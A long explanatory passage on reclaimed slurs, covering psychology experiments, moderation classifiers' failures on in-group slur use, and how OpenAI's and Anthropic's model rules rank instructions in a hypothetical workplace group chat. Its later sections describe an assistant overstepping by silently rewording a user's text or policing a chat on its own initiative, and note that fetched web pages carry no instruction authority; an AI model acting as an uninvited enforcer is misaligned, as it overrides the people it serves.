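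Galinsky's team studied people who label themselves, but friends also call each other by reclaimed slurs. *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the earlier work and added this case. (The lead author is the psychologist Mauro Bianchi, not the philosopher Claudia Bianchi.) In the first study, 158 men, nearly all of them gay, each recalled one of three occasions: when they had used an anti-gay slur for themselves, when a gay man had used one for them, or when a straight man had. Those who had never had that experience could imagine it. In the second study, 99 gay men recalled all three. The men then rated how negative the word had felt and how powerful they had felt, both from 1 to 7.

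| Average rating | Used it for himself | A gay man used it for him | A straight man used it for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity, first study | 4.33 | 3.93 | 6.25 |
| Negativity, second study | 3.58 | 4.04 | 6.30 |
| Power, first study | 5.19 | 4.24 | 2.92 |
| Power, second study | 5.55 | 4.25 | 2.46 |

In both studies, the slur felt far less negative when a gay man used it for himself or heard it from another gay man than when he heard it from a straight man. The gaps between labelling oneself and hearing the slur from a straight man were all larger than one standard deviation, which is large for social psychology. The replication therefore succeeded, and it extended the finding from individuals to friends.

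A score of 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the men remembered the word as roughly neutral, rather than complimentary, when another gay man used it. In the second study, about a quarter of the descriptions of another gay man using the slur counted as blatant stigmatisation, meaning an insult, an attack or discrimination.

The second study also left out people who lacked any of the three experiences, which excluded 235 of the 340 who opened the questionnaire. Everyone who remained had called themselves by an anti-gay slur at some point. Owen would have qualified, but Marcus probably wouldn't if he has only ever had the word shouted at him. Because the results come from people who had already tried reclaiming a slur, they can't show how reclaiming one feels to people who never wanted to.

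Memory causes another difficulty, because a man who recalls a friend's joke and a man who recalls abuse in the street are remembering events that differ in tone, place and danger as well as speaker. Bianchi and colleagues argue that feeling powerful makes the word feel less negative, but they acknowledge that people might instead feel powerful because the word has stopped hurting.

The claim that observers also see the speaker as more powerful has held up less well. Klysing, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, gave 276 people a short story about a man or woman who self-labelled with a descriptive term ("gay" or "lesbian"), a reclaimed one ("queer") or a slur. A gay man who used the slur seemed to have less agency than one who used another label, and no more influence or control. The label a lesbian woman used did not affect how powerful she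 seemed. Readers also found "queer" more offensive than the descriptive labels, even though philosophers treat it as the standard example of successful reclamation.

Observers from different groups also judge a slur differently. Sturaro, Suitner and Fasoli (2023), in *When is Self-labeling Seen as Reclaiming?*, showed 407 people in Italy a picture of a man at a Pride parade, holding a sign that said either that he was gay or that he was a f—. The caption presented him as either gay or a straight supporter. Gay, lesbian and bisexual observers found the slur less offensive from the gay man than from the straight one, while straight observers made no significant distinction between the two. If that holds elsewhere, a straight friend like Hannah, who readily accepts Owen's right to the word, may be unusual.

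Conditions favoured reclamation, because the Pride parade in the picture made the man's attitude fairly obvious and most of the observers were young and progressive. Even so, the observers thought the sign with the slur supported the LGBTQ+ community less than the sign saying "gay". The example of Owen's burnt rice gives a reader much less evidence of the speaker's attitude.

### What happens to people who overhear it?

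Most of this research concerns people who use the word or judge those who do. Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026), in *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*, studied how hearing it affects people outside the conversation. Their three experiments had 489, 242 and 181 participants, all in Poland. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, describes how the experiments worked.

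In the first experiment, 489 straight adults thought they were evaluating software that makes recordings from crowded places easier to understand. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of this second group that the recording came from a Pride parade and half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then heard new recordings of ordinary homophobic abuse, rated how offensive they were, and answered questions about accepting gay people, for example as neighbours or family members.

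Conservative and moderate listeners who had heard the slur in the Pride setting rated the later abuse as less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. This effect, which psychologists call desensitisation, was associated with lower acceptance of gay people. It wasn't statistically significant among liberals. Desensitisation occurred again in the second experiment, which repeated the procedure with 242 conservatives.

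This resembles the effect of ordinary abuse. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) had already linked frequent exposure to hate speech with lower sensitivity to it and greater prejudice, using two national surveys and a small experiment. The new result is that a Pride setting didn't prevent the effect. The reported effect is relative to neutral remarks, so it doesn't show that reclaimed slurs do more damage than ordinary ones.

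The third experiment involved 181 gay people. Hearing the slur lowered their mood about as much in the Pride setting as in the ordinary one, and software that analysed their facial expressions measured similar levels of negative emotion in both. Hearing the supposedly friendly use also didn't protect them from the abuse they heard afterwards. Puchała and colleagues conclude that the harm of reclaimed homophobic language may outweigh its benefits.

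That conclusion is broader than the experiments support. Listeners had to infer that the use was friendly mainly from being told where the recording came from. They didn't know the speakers and couldn't reply. Owen's friends know he is gay, know how he jokes and can tell him to stop. On several of the philosophical accounts, those things make a reclaimed use friendly. A stranger's voice and a mention of Pride may not be enough to show that the use is friendly, especially to listeners who dislike Pride.

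The Polish setting may also matter. Petrova notes that LGBT people in Poland face heavy legal restrictions and that hostile rhetoric is common in public life. A gay listener who often hears the slur used as an insult has good reason to flinch before working out who is speaking. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that slurs may be harder to reclaim where oppression is stronger, and the men in their studies were mostly British, American and Portuguese. Running the same experiment in several countries would test this suggestion.

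The recordings were also short. The third experiment found no change in gay participants' sense of power or in internalised homophobia (prejudice against themselves that gay people have absorbed). A few clips may be too little to change either, so this isn't good evidence that years of exposure would be harmless. The experiments don't show how long the lower mood lasts. People in a group chat read the slur rather than hear it, so the effect there could be weaker, or stronger because the message stays on the screen.

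The two groups of findings are easier to reconcile if we separate taking part from overhearing. Bianchi and colleagues asked people about exchanges in which they had used the slur or someone had used it for them. Puchała and colleagues tested people who happened to be listening. The same message could make Owen feel more confident and Marcus feel worse, and neither would be wrong about its effect on him. Marcus is somewhere between a participant and an overhearer, since he belongs to the chat but the joke wasn't about him and he never chose to join in.

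An assistant can change how listeners encounter a word by quoting it outside its original conversation. If it quotes Owen's joke in Tom's summary, Tom reads the word without the tone of the evening or the thirty messages around it. If it quotes the joke in a public reply, strangers with differing political views read it, which is closer to the Polish experiments than to a chat among four friends.

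Not every word that people object to has measurable effects of this kind. Some universities and businesses publish guides that advise against everyday phrases such as "master bedroom" and "blind review". *Is the phrase "master bedroom" actually harmful?* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people generally didn't find such words offensive, and reading them in a story didn't lower their well-being. An assistant shouldn't assume that a word hurts most listeners just because a guide advises against it, or that a slur is harmless just because the speaker is friendly.

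### What can "the community accepts" mean?

How much a community appears to accept a word depends on the question asked, as the figures for "Latinx" show. In 2023, 47% of Hispanic adults had heard of the word and 75% of those opposed it, so about 35% of all Hispanic adults opposed it. A critic of the word can truthfully say that 96% of the people it describes had never used it for themselves, while a supporter can truthfully say that only about a third of them opposed it.

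A majority view also says little about a particular conversation. Suppose that 80% of gay men accept in-group jokes with the f-word and 20% object. It would be fair to say that gay men generally accept them. But if p is the share who object, the chance that a random group of n gay men includes at least one objector is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.2, that is 59% in a group of four and 89% in a group of ten. The same calculation applies to rarely used words. Only 4% of Hispanic adults have called themselves Latinx, but a random group of twenty has a 56% chance of including at least one who has, and is almost certain to include someone who opposes the word. So an assistant that works with many groups should expect to meet both people who use such a word for themselves and people who oppose it.

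People who dislike such jokes may avoid friends who make them, so a chat among friends isn't a random sample and probably has fewer objectors than the formula predicts. National figures are therefore an even poorer guide to what four particular people accept. The assistant doesn't need to estimate anything in this chat, because Marcus has already written that he objects.

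## Can automated systems tell a reclaimed word from an attack?

An assistant with access to Marcus's complaint can identify the conflict in the group, but most software that judges messages has much less context. A moderation classifier may receive only "Burnt the rice again, I'm such a f—" and have to decide whether somebody is attacking gay men. It may get this wrong because it judges the slur without the words around it, which better software could fix. But the message may also not contain enough information to decide, and then better software won't help.

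### A short history, 2017 to 2024

For most of the past decade, the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw. A website sent it a short text and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a conversation. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times used it for readers' comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that it scored each text without information about the sender, the target or the rest of the conversation. Owen and the stranger in the car would have got the same score for the same words. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the tool rated even "I am a gay man" as toxic.

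Some of the errors came from the people who labelled the training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that researchers often used to train classifiers. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Annotators were more likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive" or "abusive", and classifiers trained on those labels learned the same bias. One classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Perspective showed a similar pattern. It gave a friendly greeting with a reclaimed form of the n-word a toxicity score of 90%, and "What's up, bro!" 7%.

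Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the author. Three separate groups rated a sample of 1,351 tweets. The first saw only the text, the second also saw the estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The first group judged that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third. So people's judgments of a text depend on who they think wrote it. The annotators may not have understood the tweets any better, however, since three-quarters of them were white and some may have wanted not to seem prejudiced.

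*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines mock impoliteness, the playful insults that some LGBTQ people trade to cope with hostility. Perspective ranked tweets from contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets from white nationalists, according to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024). This may not be a malfunction by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because a racist tweet can be more politely worded than a joke. But a platform that removed posts by toxicity score would remove the drag queens' posts before the white nationalists'.

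### What happens when the program knows who is speaking?

Dorn and colleagues built a test called QueerReclaimLex to separate the effects of the word, the sentence and the speaker. They collected tweets that a classifier had rated highly toxic, although the non-binary users who wrote them seemed to use a slur without malice. Removing the slur left 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", which they filled with eight words ranging from "queer" to the f-word. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the results. Two were assigned to each text, and each judged it twice, once assuming the author was in-group and once assuming the author was out-group.

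The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% harmful from an out-group author. The gap is much bigger than in IYKYK, the collection of posts from the previous section, partly because nine of the eleven criteria for harm in the annotators' instructions, including the pejorative use of a slur, applied only to out-group authors. The study is therefore better evidence of whether programs can apply a rule that depends on the author's group than of how many people accept that rule.

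The test covered two classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models. The language models received the same definition of harm as the annotators. One version of the prompt contained only the definition and the post. A second added that an in-group member had written the post, and a third added four worked examples, each with an explanation. The table gives the five systems' F1 scores for finding harmful posts by in-group authors.

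| | Definition and text only | Author's identity added | Identity and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With the simplest prompt, the three models barely beat a program that flagged every text, which would have an F1 score of about 0.27 (precision 0.155, recall 1). GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful texts, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Stating the author's identity in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 a little and the other two not at all, even though identity was decisive in the definition of harm. Worked examples helped two of the models considerably but made Mistral worse.

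The models' scores also depended on the particular slur. With the simplest prompt, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5% in the annotators' judgments. This dependence weakened as the prompt gave more context.

The programs did worst on texts that make it clear the author belongs to the group, for example by calling its members "us". GPT-3.5's precision fell to 0.05 on these texts, which means that 19 of every 20 it flagged were harmless. Part of the drop occurred because few of the texts were harmful. The reported figures suggest only about 15 of 464, so even a fairly accurate program would have produced more false positives than correct flags. But a program that used cues like "us" to identify group members would have flagged far fewer harmless texts.

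### What is replacing Perspective?

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and the company is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Platforms are turning to policy-as-prompt moderation, in which a language model applies a written policy to each text. This ought to suit reclaimed slurs, because a platform can allow self-directed use by adding a sentence to its policy instead of collecting thousands of examples and training a new classifier.

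In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited four systems built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. They compared these with four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and one they call WildChat) and included Perspective to represent the older approach.

Each system judged the 300 IYKYK posts, which cover the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. Chance and Chang took the majority view of at least five in-group annotators as the correct answer. The audit used a rough division, merging pride and insular reclamation into "reclaimed" and treating everything else as "derogatory". When Marcus quotes Owen's joke to object to it, he is neither reclaiming the word nor insulting anyone, but his message would have to go into one of the two categories.

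About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. A program that ignored the text and always answered "reclaimed" would therefore be right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, and only when their prompts included extra definitions. The program that always gives the same answer would also get a respectable F1 score for finding reclaimed posts, because its precision would be 0.59 and its recall 1:

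F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. The program would agree with the annotators 59% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 59%, so its kappa would be 0. The real systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three words. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models.

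All the systems did worst on the n-word. Nearly every kappa for it was negative, and the best, from Llama 3, was 0.04. Chance and Chang point out that such errors burden Black users most, and they suspect that the systems reflect the language of dominant groups, though their data can't establish the cause. Unreliable labels could also explain the errors. The IYKYK annotators agreed least about whether the n-word was reclaimed and most about the b-word, on which the systems did best. If annotators hardly agree, the majority view among five of them depends partly on luck, which no program can predict. Both explanations could be true, and collecting more judgments on each post would help to separate them.

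WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its F1 score was 0. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not posts about friends. But platforms increasingly reuse moderation systems in settings they weren't built for, and a platform that used WildGuard to moderate posts would flag every reclaimed slur in a collection like this one.

LlamaGuard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics, which doesn't obviously cover a man joking about himself. But the model flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and the n-word at high rates, and nearly always labelled them as hate, just as it did with attacks. A platform can therefore publish a sensible policy and still get decisions that don't follow it. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, but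 it also gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores close to zero.

### Does it help to explain reclamation to the model?

Chance and Chang also tested steering, which here means changing a system's behaviour through its instructions, without retraining it. In the first round, they told each text-writing model that it was a content moderation assistant and asked whether the slur in a post was reclaimed or derogatory, without defining either term. In the second round, they told the model that it was an expert in sociolinguistics and should assume the author was in-group. They also defined both terms and described eight contexts in which a slur can appear, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself. They compared the answers from both rounds with the annotators' majority view.

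F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The definitions may not account for all of the gains. When the IYKYK annotators judged reclamation, they also assumed an in-group author, which the first prompt didn't mention. So in the first round, the models were answering a slightly different question from the annotators. A third prompt that added only the assumption would show how much the definitions contributed.

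Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma differently because it doesn't write answers. It takes a policy and a text and returns the probability that the text violates the policy, and they counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. They ran it once with its standard hate speech policy, which mentions racial slurs, and once with an added statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system.

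The added statement lowered ShieldGemma's scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so the lower scores for reclaimed posts don't show that the model was applying the exception. The average reduction was 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

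Suppose a reclaimed post starts with a score of 0.60 and an attack with 0.55, so ShieldGemma flags both. After the average reductions, they score 0.47 and 0.49, and ShieldGemma passes both, which is correct for the reclaimed post but wrong for the attack. F1 still rises across the whole collection because most posts are reclaimed and the system had been flagging too many of them. However, the improved F1 of 0.64 is lower than the 0.74 that a program would get by answering "reclaimed" every time.

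Adding such a sentence to a platform's policy therefore mostly makes its moderation more lenient. That may be reasonable if false positives are the bigger problem, but the platform should expect to miss more attacks. Platforms that use LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard don't have this option, because training has fixed those models' criteria.

The models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. In the first round, they often pointed to details in the post, such as a laughing emoji or a hashtag, and described reclaimed uses of the b-word as affectionate or playful. In the second round, they mostly repeated the definitions. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became leading terms in their explanations of reclaimed uses of all three slurs. "Reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. If an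 assistant told Marcus that Owen's joke expressed camaraderie, Marcus would have little reason to think it had understood the joke.

Most models identified the context of a slur more accurately when given a description of each type, but the best, Gemma 2, was still right only 41% of the time. WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight contexts at random. In a group chat, a program that confuses quoting a slur with using one could warn Hannah for defending Owen.

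The audited models date from about 2024 and are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The newer models may avoid some of these errors, especially confusing quotation with use, so the audit is weak evidence about how they perform. It is more relevant to the small, cheap models that a platform might run on every post, because the audited versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were also small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

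### Does the author's profile help?

If the text of a post isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to give the program information about the author. MultiPRIDE, a competition held in early 2026, tested this. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes how 19 teams built systems to decide whether LGBTQ-related terms in social media posts were reclaimed. The 4,983 posts were in Italian, Spanish and English and dated from 2020 to 2022. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. In one part of the competition the systems received only the post, and in another, for Italian and Spanish, they also received the short biography from the author's profile.

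The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed posts and for all other posts. A system therefore can't score well by ignoring the rarer class.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Annotators' agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
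| Best macro F1, post and biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | not tested |

A program could have earned much of the high Italian score by memorising a list of words. Three forms of one Italian slur appeared 61 times in the test posts and were reclaimed every time, while "trans" appeared 456 times and was reclaimed only five times. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that they selected posts containing positive words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which systems might learn to treat as signs of reclamation. That shortcut would not help with Owen's message about burnt rice, which contains no such word.

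The English results are weaker than they look in the table. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes an entry that came fifth with a macro F1 of 0.62, the average of 0.93 for ordinary posts and 0.31 for reclaimed ones. It found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and about 70% of the posts it labeled reclaimed were not reclaimed. The winning English system used a database of reclaimed terms and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer model than those in the *Policy Over Purpose* audit, but its macro F1 was only 0.02 higher.

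Including users' biographies hardly helped. Teams entered 22 systems both with and without them, and 14 did worse with them. The largest gain was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams blamed the biographies, many of which contain only phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". A speaker's identity may still matter a great deal to what a slur means, but profiles like these don't reveal it.

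### Does the surrounding conversation help?

The messages around a post might reveal more than a profile does. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the meaning of a sentence depends on the conversation, the community's norms and the relationship between the people involved. They also cite evidence that Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that challenge hateful remarks) as hateful. This error is understandable when a program is given a reply without the remark it answers.

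Adding context helps systems modestly, at least in the one result that Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues report from earlier research. Access to the thread or information about its topic raised macro F1 by up to 5.5 points out of 100. That research concerned hate speech about the pandemic in varieties of Spanish, where the topic alone may reveal a good deal, so the gain could be quite different for reclaimed slurs. The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that context can change human judgments too, although their annotators learned about the author rather than the conversation.

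A careful reader of our group chat would conclude that Owen wasn't attacking anyone, because he has mentioned that he is gay, he was talking about himself, and his friends took it as a joke until Marcus objected. A classifier might conclude the opposite from Marcus's message, because people often object to attacks, and a program trained mainly on abuse could learn to treat an objection as a sign of it. The full thread also contains the slur four times instead of once, which makes a mistake more likely if the program reacts mostly to the word.

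Timing is another difficulty. A moderation system that acts as soon as Owen sends his joke can read the earlier messages but not his friends' replies. If it waits for the replies, it will have better evidence, but a real attack will stay visible in the meantime. If Tom asks an assistant for a summary thirty messages later, the assistant doesn't have this problem because the replies are already there.

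### What if nobody knows who is speaking?

Even a program that interprets a conversation perfectly may not be able to identify who the speaker is. Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes impossible to determine a speaker's social identity. For example, guest41 posted Owen's sentence under a public recipe. Suppose that of every 100 people who post that exact sentence, 70 are gay men joking about themselves and 30 are straight men whose joke is that being gay is shameful. A program given only the sentence has to classify all 100 the same way, so it will be wrong about at least 30 of them, however capable it is.

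The platform could take people's word about their identity, but such claims become less reliable once people gain something by making them. Suppose that 60 gay men and 40 straight men on a platform call themselves the f-word. At first, 30 of the gay men mention that they are gay, and two of the straight men pretend to be, so 30 of the 32 claims (94%) are true. If the platform exempts everyone who makes the claim, and 18 more straight men start to pretend, only 30 of the 50 claims (60%) are true. The 30 gay men who prefer not to announce their sexuality still have their jokes removed.

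Checking people's claims about their identity would be worse, because people don't carry documents proving that they are gay, and a platform that demanded evidence would have to store it. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence on the Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, Transgender, and Queer Community* (2023), a review of research, lists the possible misuse of information about people's sexuality among the concerns LGBTQ people may have about AI. Dorn and colleagues note that publicly classifying someone as trans or non-binary can cause harm, especially to people who conceal their identity for safety.

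One MultiPRIDE team trained a model to estimate from people's tweets and biographies how likely they were to belong to the LGBTQ+ community, and used the estimate to help detect reclamation. The team's best Italian score was 0.86, lower than the 0.90 of the organisers' own simple system, which made no such estimate. The approach might work better with more data, but it would mean keeping a guess about the sexuality of everyone who posts. Those guesses could mislabel a straight man or expose a gay man who hasn't told his family.

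Workplace assistants with memory raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Owen's friends were his colleagues, and the assistant remembered that he was gay in order to interpret his jokes correctly. If a new colleague asked why the assistant had left the message up, an honest answer could out Owen.

Even a verified identity would not always settle what a message means. The QueerReclaimLex annotators judged some texts harmful even when the author belonged to the group the slur targets, often because the author was applying the slur to someone else. A gay man can use the f-slur to bully another gay man, and an exemption based only on identity would allow it.

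Chance and Chang suggest automating only the decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers, with policies the affected communities helped to write. Reviewers could read the thread and recognise a quotation. But they wouldn't know who guest41 is either, so someone would still have to decide whether it is worse to remove a harmless joke or to leave an insult up.

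## Should the platform's rules decide?

A written policy can settle in advance whether it is worse to remove a harmless joke or leave an insult up. An assistant could apply the same policy to Owen's joke. But "the platform" usually means several organisations with different rules, and some of them cannot instruct the assistant directly.

### Who can give an assistant rules?

Suppose Owen, Marcus, Hannah and Tom work for a catering company that has added Claude to their Slack channel. Rules come from the company (the operator), Slack (the host platform), Anthropic (the AI developer that trained Claude), and the office manager, who moderates the channel and can delete messages.

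| Party | How its rules reach the assistant | What it can do if the assistant breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Through training, and through instructions that outrank everyone else's | Retrain the model, or cut off the operator |
| Operator | Through standing instructions | Rewrite the instructions, or switch the assistant off |
| Host platform | Through its contract with the operator | Block the assistant from the service |
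| Moderator | Through messages in the conversation, like any other participant | Delete what the assistant wrote |

If Slack banned a word, Claude wouldn't automatically know. Slack's terms bind the catering company, which would have to include the ban in its own instructions to Claude. The office manager is in an even weaker position. If she types "no slurs in here", Claude gives her message the same weight as any other participant's, unless the company has told it to give hers more.

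Meta, which is developer, operator and host all at once on WhatsApp, can build a WhatsApp rule straight into the assistant.

Even the developer's rules don't guarantee how a model will behave, because training only makes the model likely to follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules it publishes.

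### What does OpenAI tell its models?

OpenAI published a new version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Those instructions usually don't address a quarrel over Owen's joke.

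Where instructions exist, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks them in a chain of command with five levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The examples below are hypothetical, except the one about the pirate.

| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | A prohibition that nobody in the conversation can lift |
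| System | OpenAI | A rule that varies with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The operator | "Never write slurs in full" |
| User | The people in the conversation | Hannah asks for an exact quotation |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Avoid swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

If the catering company has told the assistant never to write slurs in full, Hannah won't get her exact quotation. Otherwise, her request stands unless OpenAI's rules prohibit it. The 2025 version also prohibited the model from producing hateful content aimed at protected groups, but allowed it to discuss such content in a suitable context, which seems to cover quoting Owen's joke in a summary.

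The host platform has no level of authority of its own. Under the 2025 version, an assistant that looks up Slack's rules with a search tool should treat the page as information rather than an instruction, because tool outputs have no authority unless someone at a higher level grants it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Most of the relevant changes are in the defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI added a default on following relevant social norms, and that it counts following social and professional norms as part of acting with care.

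This default works well when people share a norm. For example, an assistant drafting a condolence letter should leave out jokes without being told. It works less well in our chat, because the participants disagree about which norm is relevant. Owen can appeal to the way some gay men talk among themselves, Marcus to ordinary consideration for a friend, and their employer to professional manners. A default on social norms needs difficult examples more than most defaults do, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

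Other parts of the Spec apply more clearly to contested terms. OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't pick a side by guessing what the user wants to hear. So it shouldn't tell a conservative user that "cis" is a slur and a progressive user that it isn't, unless they asked it to argue those positions.

The assistant also shouldn't replace a user's decision with its own prediction of what they would decide after more thought. OpenAI's example, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, is an angry email the sender may later regret. Suppose Owen asks for a party invitation with the f-word in the headline. The assistant can point out that Marcus is on the guest list, but it shouldn't quietly swap the word for a milder one because it expects Owen to change his mind.

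The assistant also shouldn't appoint itself to police the chat. In the 2025 version, OpenAI rules out acting as an enforcer of morality. It also gives the case of a user who is having difficulties with a peer, where the assistant can suggest ways to raise the matter but must never message the peer on its own initiative. The underlying idea, which OpenAI explained in March 2026, is that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. So a model that concluded society would be better off with fewer slurs would still have no mandate to police Owen's language.

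### What if two users give opposite instructions?

In OpenAI's 2025 version, an instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level contradicts it. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially the same in the 2026 version, so this rule is probably still in it.

Following the latest request makes obvious sense when only one person is asking. If you ask for an answer in French and then say "actually, English", you want English. Now suppose Marcus and Hannah both address the assistant in the channel.

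At 7:00 Marcus writes, "Please don't spell that word out in here." At 7:10 Hannah writes, "Always spell words out, asterisks are silly." At 7:30 Tom asks for his summary. Both instructions come from users, so the later one, Hannah's, replaces Marcus's, and Tom's summary spells out the slur. If Marcus repeats his request at 7:25, the summary uses asterisks instead. The outcome depends on who wrote last, so Marcus and Hannah each have a reason to keep repeating their instructions.

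The 2025 message format makes this hard to avoid. Each message carries a role, such as "developer" or "user", but has no field to identify which user sent it. A product can include names in the message text, but they don't give anyone more authority. The hierarchy therefore treats conflicting instructions from Marcus and Hannah as if they came from the same person.

The result is better if we suppose that Marcus and Hannah were talking to each other and only Tom has asked the assistant for anything. The product then passes the thread to the model as quoted material, which has no authority. Neither Marcus nor Hannah has given an instruction, so the order of their messages no longer matters. Their views still count as evidence, because OpenAI tells the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets a request. The assistant could reasonably conclude that Tom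 wants to know what happened and doesn't need the word spelled out in full.

The two readings differ greatly, and the choice between them may depend on how engineers feed a Slack thread to the model, which none of the four friends can see. An operator can avoid this problem by setting a rule for the whole channel. Similarly, OpenAI's now-retired ChatGPT group chats let people set custom instructions for each group. But such instructions only help if the group agrees on who may edit them, because if everyone can, whoever edits them last sets the rule.

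Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the new guidance on context, the model also shouldn't treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Hannah's request for one exact quotation therefore doesn't change the channel's policy. Inferred preferences can never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Three years of rude jokes in a channel might suggest that its members don't mind slurs, but this wouldn't outweigh a plain request from Marcus to the assistant.

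Cornelißen also describes contextual integrity, the principle that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. The same principle applies if Owen has told ChatGPT in private that he is gay. That fact would help explain his joke to Tom, but the assistant shouldn't put it in a summary unless Owen has already told the channel.

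### What does Anthropic tell Claude?

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude acts on instructions from three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, operators and users. The host platform is not one of them. Anthropic can add guidelines on specific subjects, which take priority over ordinary helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. According to a Lawfare commentary, the constitution's values supersede any other instructions, rules or policies from Anthropic or a user.

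The constitution deals with several users more directly than OpenAI's rule about later messages. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise different users and what each has authority over, much as a firm puts one person in charge of design and another in charge of the budget. The catering company could put the office manager in charge of wording. Claude would then have a reason to follow her 7:00 message even if Hannah wrote something else at 7:10. But if the company hasn't assigned that authority, the arrangement gives neither Marcus nor Hannah priority over the other.

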